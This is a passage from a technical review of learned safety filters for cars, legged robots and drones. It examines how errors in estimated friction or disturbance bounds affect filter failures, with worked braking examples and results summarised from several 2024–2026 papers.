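A critic that takes friction as an input returns the value for whatever friction coefficient it receives, even if the road has a different one. When Borquez and colleagues simulated an engine failure, the controller received the new turning limit immediately. A real car has to estimate friction while it drives, and an error in the estimate changes when the safety filter intervenes.

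Suppose the braking car is travelling at 20 m/s and its last-resort filter receives the estimate μ_q. The filter starts braking at a gap of 20.39/μ_q metres, but the car needs 20.39/μ metres to stop. If μ is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.9, the car overshoots by 2.8 m. The same error of 0.1 on a road with μ = 0.3 makes it overshoot by 17.0 m. An estimate that is too low does no harm in this example, because the car stops farther from the obstacle.

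### Estimating friction from the car's motion

*Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) describes the common approach. A simplified model of the car predicts its motion, and an algorithm such as a Kalman filter uses each new measurement to update its estimates of the tyre forces and slip. The difference between the measured and predicted motion then gives an estimate of the friction limit.

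Gentle driving provides little evidence about the friction limit. All the methods compared in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) need a lot of tyre slip to identify friction. The simulated test drive therefore included aggressive driving and abrupt changes of surface, and it remains uncertain how well the methods would work on everyday journeys. For example, a car that brakes with a force of 0.2 times its weight slows down by 2.0 m/s every second on any surface with a friction coefficient μ of at least 0.2. The driver learns that μ is at least 0.2, but not whether it is 0.3 or 0.9.

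### A friction-conditioned filter for a full-size car

*Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, by Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, measures how much a wrong friction value degrades a filter that keeps a car between the edges of a track. The vehicle model has eight state variables: position along the track, distance from the centre line, heading error, speed, turning rate, sideslip (the angle between where the car points and where it moves), steering angle, and driving or braking force. The controls are the rates at which the steering angle and the force change, so the critic accounts for the time that steering and braking take. The safety margin is the half-width of the track minus the distance of the car's centre of gravity from the centre line.

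The critic receives the state, a friction coefficient between 0.4 and 2.0, a number that scales an adversarial disturbance, and the shape of the track edges over the next 254 m. At each step, the filter tests 129 possible controls. A control passes if it keeps the predicted value from becoming negative or falling too quickly, and the filter picks the passing control closest to the driver's command. If no control passes, a learned recovery policy takes over.

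In simulation, the researchers used a driving controller designed to demand too much of the tyres. Without a filter, the car left the track in every run. With a filter that received the correct friction, it had no violations in 30 runs at each of six friction values from 0.4 to 2.0. This was true both on tracks from the training set and on 11 unfamiliar ones. On the training tracks, the car was at most 2% slower than with critics trained separately for each friction. With a critic trained only for μ = 0.92, the car had no violations at that friction, but it left the track in every run at 0.4 and 0.6, and in 33% to 57% of runs at 1.2 and above.

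### The cost of a wrong value

Sahin and colleagues then gave the filter wrong values on purpose. They paired nine true friction values from 0.52 to 1.32 with nine values given to the filter, and simulated 30 runs for each of the 81 pairs. The table shows some of the results.

| True friction | Queried friction | Runs that left the track |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
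| 0.92 | 0.62 or 1.22 | about 90% |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |

Errors of up to about 0.10 caused no violations, but the failure rate rose steeply beyond that. Thirty runs are too few to rule out occasional failures, since a true failure rate of 9% would still produce 30 safe runs about 6% of the time. The differences in the table are still large enough to be informative, especially in the last two rows. Overestimating friction by 0.20 on a fairly slippery track was much more dangerous than underestimating it by the same amount.

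If the queried friction is too high, the critic rates states as recoverable when they are unrecoverable on the real surface. The filter then intervenes less often and later. It changed 60% of the commands at the highest queried friction, compared with 92% at the lowest.

Failures are more surprising when the queried friction is too low, because the car has more grip than the filter assumes. A positive V(s, μ_q) means some policy keeps a car with friction μ_q on the track, but that policy may not work with more grip. It works for a straight-line stop, where full braking is best on every surface. In a bend, however, the right steering angle depends on the grip.

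Sahin and colleagues attribute these failures to the filter's own cautious commands. In a rough calculation, if the tyres are at their limit and μ is 0.92 instead of the estimated 0.72, the car's sideways acceleration is 2.0 m/s² higher than expected. After one second, the car is about 1 m farther to the side, on test tracks with a half-width of only 3.4 m. The filter can correct its course at every step, but it bases each correction on the same wrong friction estimate. A low estimate also shrinks the set of states that the critic rates as recoverable. At ordinary speeds the car may already be outside this set, in which case the recovery policy has to drive, using the same wrong estimate.

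The researchers also tested the filter on a full-size electric car while a professional driver tried to leave a marked corridor. The filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time, and the car's centre of gravity stayed inside the corridor in every session. It also stayed inside when the filter received a friction value of 0.80, 0.85 or 1.00, although the surface's estimated friction was 0.92.

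These values are all within the range that caused no failures in simulation. The first simulated failures occurred at 0.72 and 1.12, which the researchers didn't try on the real car. They drove only on dry pavement and on two course shapes, and the safety margin didn't account for the car's width. They also chose the friction values themselves, so the tests don't show how the filter would perform with an estimator that updates the value during the drive.

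### The minimum over a band of frictions

One precaution is to query several frictions around the estimate and use the lowest value. Sahin and colleagues tried this with a band of 10% on either side:

V_band(s) = min over μ from 0.9μ_q to 1.1μ_q of V(s, μ)

This version had no violations either. On the unfamiliar tracks, it made the car slower at all six frictions, by 0.5% to 8%. It changed a larger share of the commands than the single-query version at μ = 2.0 (75.9% instead of 69.9%), but a slightly smaller share at μ = 0.92.

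In these tests, the true friction was always at the centre of the band. For an estimate of 0.92, the band runs from 0.83 to 1.01, and a single query was already robust to errors of that size. The results therefore show the downside of using the band but not how much protection it adds. To cover a true friction of 0.72, the band would have to extend 22% below the 0.92 estimate.

The band minimum can also overstate what the car can guarantee. It is V_known for the band, which can be above V_fixed because each V(s, μ) assumes a policy chosen with μ known. At the fork with ice on one side, for example, V_known is +1 even for a robot that can't see the ice.

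The filter adds a stricter test, because it requires one control to pass for the whole band. At the fork, neither direction would pass this test. But the value stays at +1 until the robot has to choose, so the filter would not stop the robot earlier. For a car in a bend, the difference between V_known and V_fixed may be small over a band as narrow as 10%, but the tests did not measure this difference.

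A critic could instead take both ends of the band as inputs and use the minimum over the band in each training target. It would then learn the switching value for that band. A single policy can guarantee at least this value for every friction in the band, except that discounting makes the learned value optimistic.

### Estimating a disturbance bound

*One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024) conditions a critic on the size of a disturbance instead of estimating friction. It models a four-legged robot with three state variables, two for position and one for heading, and two controls, forward speed and turning rate. Slipping, extra weight and inaccurate leg movements are treated as a disturbance that makes the robot move differently from its commands. The critic receives the state, a laser scan of the surroundings, and upper limits on the disturbance in position and heading.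 It learns from values that were computed on a grid in 1,000 random environments and that assume the worst disturbance within those limits at every moment.

While the robot moves, the filter compares where it is now with where the commands of the last two seconds should have taken it:

d ≈ (actual state − predicted state) / 2 s

If the robot ends up 0.4 m from the predicted position, the estimated disturbance is 0.2 m/s. The filter collects these estimates over another two seconds, discards the most extreme fifth, and sets the limit at the mean plus two standard deviations. With a mean of 0.2 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, the limit would be 0.3 m/s.

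The researchers tested the filter in simulation among random obstacles, with friction and added weight near the ends of the ranges used to train the walking policies. The table shows how many of 100 runs ended in a collision.

| Controller | No filter | Filter without disturbance estimate | Full filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy from *Agile But Safe* | 25% | 35% | 9% |
| Planner that avoids obstacles | 28% | 22% | 0% |
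| Planner that ignores obstacles | 80% | 79% | 8% |

Without the disturbance estimate, the filter hardly helped and sometimes made things worse. The value network from *Agile But Safe*, which receives no information about friction, reduced the collision rate of its own fast policy only from 25% to 20%. The full filter's advantage over that network was largest on low-friction ground and depended on the disturbance estimate.

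Lin and colleagues tested a real robot on a floor partly covered with an oil-soaked tarp. The fast policy collided in eight of ten runs when using its original value network, compared with one of ten when using the new filter. Across five controllers, the new filter had nine collisions in 50 runs on the slippery course and one in 50 on the dry course. The new filter also keeps an extra margin of 0.49 m to allow for errors in its own network, so the comparison with the original network doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation.

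An estimate based on past motion takes time to reflect a change. Half a second after the robot steps onto oil, only a quarter of the data in the latest two-second comparison comes from the oily floor. Lin and colleagues identify this delay as one cause of the remaining collisions. Another is that the disturbance can exceed the estimated limit. The filter can also be too cautious, since it is designed for worst-case disturbances. In crowded spaces, a large estimated limit can stop the robot.

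### Disturbances that vary in space

A drone that descends between tall buildings may meet stronger wind on the way down. If its critic takes the current wind limit as an input, the value is computed as if that limit will stay the same, so the drone may enter a place it can't escape once the wind increases. *From Space to Time* (Tonkens, Yip and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the limit grow during the flight that the critic evaluates. For a moving drone, wind that varies from place to place also varies over time. If the wind changes by at most L per metre and the drone's speed is at most v, the wind at the drone changes by at most Lv per second.

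The critic takes the growth rate r as an input. If the current disturbance is d̄ and the largest possible one is d_max, the limit reaches its maximum after

t_return = (d_max − d̄) / r

Before the disturbance can grow to d_max, the drone must be able to reach a region where it can stay safe even at d_max, such as open sky above the buildings. For example, if the disturbance is currently 0.4, d_max is 1.0 and the disturbance can grow by 0.2 per second, the drone has three seconds to get there. This corresponds to the slow-drift case between V_fixed and V_switch, where the adversary gains strength gradually.

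In a simulated city, the drone received a wind measurement four times per second and had to approach ten goals in turn. The table compares filters based on values computed on a grid, each tested over 50 flights.

| Wind limit assumed by the filter | Flights with a violation | Mean closest distance to goals |
|---|---|---|
| Current limit, held constant | 96% | 1.09 |
| Largest limit everywhere | 0% | 1.95 |
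| Current limit, growing over time | 2% | 0.78 |

With the largest limit everywhere, the drone often never left its initial safe region. The growing limit was almost as safe and let the drone get much closer to the goals. When a neural network replaced the grid, violations rose from 2% to 34%, compared with 90% for a network that assumed a constant limit. Tonkens and colleagues attribute most of this increase to errors in the network, since many violations happened outside the windy areas.

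They also flew a small real drone among stacked boxes. Real gusts would have been too strong for it, so they simulated wind by altering the position data the controller received. The drone completed all five flights with the growing limit but crashed in four of five with a constant one.

The filter uses a recent estimate of the rate r, so if the wind starts to increase faster than before, the drone may have less time than t_return. The guaranteed version is more cautious because it uses the highest possible rate throughout. Both versions also need accurate measurements of the disturbance, and a car can't easily measure friction accurately during gentle driving.

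### A critic that receives a belief

The controller may know that some parameters are more likely than others without knowing which is correct. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, define a safety value that takes these probabilities as an input. Let b(θ) be the probability of θ given everything observed so far in the run. This distribution is the controller's belief, and the pair (s, b) is called the information state. The value Q(s, b, a) is the highest probability of never failing after action a. With g(s) = 1 if the state is safe and 0 otherwise, it obeys the equation

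Q(s, b, a) = g(s) Σ_o P(o | s, b, a) max over a′ of Q(s′, b′, a′)

Here o is the next observation, which includes the next state s′. Its probability averages over the belief, and Bayes' rule then updates the belief:

P(o | s, b, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) P_θ(o | s, a)

b′(θ) = b(θ) P_θ(o | s, a) / P(o | s, b, a)

This recursion isn't a contraction in general, so Li and colleagues also define a discounted version:

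Q(s, b, a) = (1−γ) g(s) + γ g(s) Σ_o P(o | s, b, a) max over a′ of Q(s′, b′, a′)

As before, 1−γ acts as the probability that the episode ends after each step, so Q is now the probability of staying safe until the episode ends.

At the fork, the robot starts out 90% sure that the ice is on the right. If it chooses immediately, it goes left and stays safe with probability 0.9. If it first tests the right-hand path with one foot, it learns where the ice is and can take the dry side, so the probe has a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.

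The value is still an expectation, though. For any policy π that can use the whole history of the run,

Q^π(s, b, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) × (probability under θ that π never fails)

The weights now come from the evidence in the current run instead of the mix of parameter values in a replay buffer. They concentrate only if the observations distinguish between parameter values.

For example, suppose the initial belief about the braking car's tyre friction is uniform from 0.3 to 0.9, and the driver briefly tests the brakes without making the tyres slip. The test rules out any friction too low to produce that braking force. The table assumes the car is still travelling at 20 m/s with a 50 m gap after the test.

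| Braking force in the test, as a share of weight | Frictions still possible | Probability of stopping in time | Worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.30–0.90 | 82% | −18.0 m |
| 0.35 | 0.35–0.90 | 90% | −8.2 m |
| 0.40 | 0.40–0.90 | 98.5% | −1.0 m |
| 0.45 | 0.45–0.90 | 100% | +4.7 m |

After the test at 0.40, a filter that requires a 95% probability of safety would let the car continue, although the car would still crash at the lowest possible frictions. The probability also depends on the initial belief. If that belief gives slippery roads little weight, they can still have little weight after a few weak observations, even when the car is on one. If the driver never brakes hard enough to learn anything about friction in this range, the belief doesn't change, and the value remains an average over the original distribution.

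### From the exact belief to a trained network

The exact belief is usually too complicated to compute, so Li, Tang and Azizan train a network called an encoder to summarize the run so far. The encoder produces a normal distribution over a short list of numbers ξ that represents the hidden task. The critic receives a single random sample of ξ, not the whole distribution. The training target also uses the same ξ for the current and the next state:

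y = (1−γ) g(s) + γ g(s) Q(s′, a′, ξ)

In the exact equation, the belief changes after each observation, which is why probing can be worthwhile, but the trained critic's target leaves out this change. If each sample represents one possible parameter, the critic also has no direct measure of the encoder's uncertainty. A robot at the fork might draw a sample for ice on the right and treat the left-hand path as safe, although the belief still gives a 10% chance of ice on the left. The encoder could learn to include its uncertainty in ξ, but the method doesn't ensure this.

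The experiments used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot. In one benchmark, the hidden task was to run either forwards or backwards, with a speed limit of 6.0. In the other, the hidden task was to run at a target speed between 0 and 3, with a limit of 1.5, so the robot had to give up some reward to stay within the limit when the target was above 1.5. The second benchmark had 100 training tasks and 30 new test tasks.

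The new method kept violations close to zero in both benchmarks and still earned competitive rewards. PEARL, an earlier method for adapting to hidden tasks, had many violations because it has no safety mechanism. Constraining PEARL's expected total cost reduced the violations but didn't bring them close to zero.

These results support the claim that the method can adapt while obeying a speed limit, but they don't test it on uncertain dynamics. Within each benchmark, the tasks differ only in their rewards, while the robot's physics and the speed limit stay the same. The exact safety value is therefore the same for every belief, and a critic could learn it without any information about the task. A test with hidden friction or mass would show whether the encoder can identify a dangerous parameter early enough.

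### Worst cases over models and measurements

A filter can also use recent evidence without averaging over what remains uncertain. *LBA-CBF* (2026) starts with a finite list of possible models and checks how well each one fits the latest motion. It keeps all the plausible models and looks for a control that meets a safety condition under every one, while staying as close as possible to the original command. The condition comes from a control barrier function, which limits how quickly the system may approach the edge of its safe set.

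The prior probabilities don't matter here, so a rare but plausible friction counts as much as a common one. After the brake test at 0.40, the filter would still have to allow for a friction of 0.40. The filter also can't rely on a different safe action for each friction, because one control has to pass for every remaining model. But the list has to include a model close enough to the real system, and the check on recent motion must not discard it.

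Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, take a similar approach to uncertain states, such as a robot's position. Their critic receives the estimated state and its covariance, which describes the likely size and direction of the error. Each new measurement can differ from the predicted one, and this surprise changes the estimate. Instead of averaging over possible surprises, the value assumes the most harmful one within a limit:

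|e_i| ≤ κ √S_ii

Here e_i is the difference between the i-th measurement and its predicted value, S_ii is the expected variance of that difference, and κ sets the level of caution. The method also enlarges the failure set by κ times the largest standard deviation of the position error.

The method was tested on the two-vehicle pursuit from Borquez's earlier work, this time with noisy estimates of the other vehicle's position. The table shows collision rates at the lowest and highest initial uncertainty.

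| Filter | Lowest initial uncertainty | Highest initial uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 25.4% |
| Ordinary filter that trusts the estimate | 30.4% | 24.3% |
| Ordinary filter with the larger fixed margin | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Estimation-aware filter | 2.5% | 0.1% |

The estimation-aware filter intervened in more than 90% of the runs, and its unsafe region was on average 14 to 37 times as large as the ordinary one. The sensors were deliberately very noisy, which accounts for part of this caution. In a test with a car that measured its position from a beacon, the estimation-aware filter and a filter with a large fixed margin both prevented all collisions, but the estimation-aware filter changed the steering 36% less.

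With κ = 3 and a two-dimensional position, the vehicle has at least a 98.9% probability of being outside the failure set at any given moment while the value is positive, assuming that the position errors follow a normal distribution with the stated covariance. The probability of a collision during the whole run can exceed 1.1%, because the bound applies to each moment separately. A constant friction coefficient could be added as another estimated state, but Paudel and Borquez tested the framework only with uncertain positions and headings.

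### Fitting the training distribution to real data

Engineers can also use real data before training, to choose the parameters that the simulator draws. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse a method that fits a normal distribution p(θ) to recorded transitions from the real system. It looks for the distribution that gives the recorded next states the highest probability:

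maximize over p: Σ_i log E_{θ∼p}[P_θ(s′_i | s_i, a_i)]

The expectation is inside the sum, so the formula treats every transition as if it had its own draw of θ. The mixed system that a parameter-blind critic learns from one-step targets rests on the same assumption. But Fickinger and colleagues prove that if the data identify a single true parameter θ*, and their other assumptions hold, the fitted distribution converges to a single point at θ* as the amount of data grows.

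With limited data, the fitted distribution may still cover a range of parameter values. The method then trains a policy for the best average return over that distribution, and a parameter-blind critic trained on the same simulations would average over it too. For example, if the fit narrows the friction range from 0.3–0.9 to 0.35–0.45, the braking car at 50 m has an average margin of −1.2 m and a worst-case margin of −8.2 m. The difference between the two margins falls from 30.7 m to 7.0 m.

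The data also have to contain evidence about the parameter. Fickinger and colleagues prove that otherwise the fit converges to a set of distributions that explain the recorded transitions equally well. Suppose a car's records contain only gentle braking, with a force of at most 0.2 times the car's weight. In the simple braking model, every friction coefficient μ above 0.2 predicts the same motion, so a distribution concentrated at 0.9 fits as well as one concentrated at 0.3. If the method settles on 0.9, the critic learns a margin of +27.3 m for the car at 50 m, although on a road with μ = 0.3 the car would overshoot by 18.0 m. More data of the same kind would not correct this error, even though the narrow distribution would make the estimate look precise.

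Assuming one true parameter value makes more sense for a robot's mass than for road friction, which changes with the surface. Data from earlier drives may come from dry asphalt when the car is now on an icy road. Fitting the distribution before training doesn't identify the current surface, so the filter still needs either a friction estimate during the drive or enough margin for every surface that remains possible.
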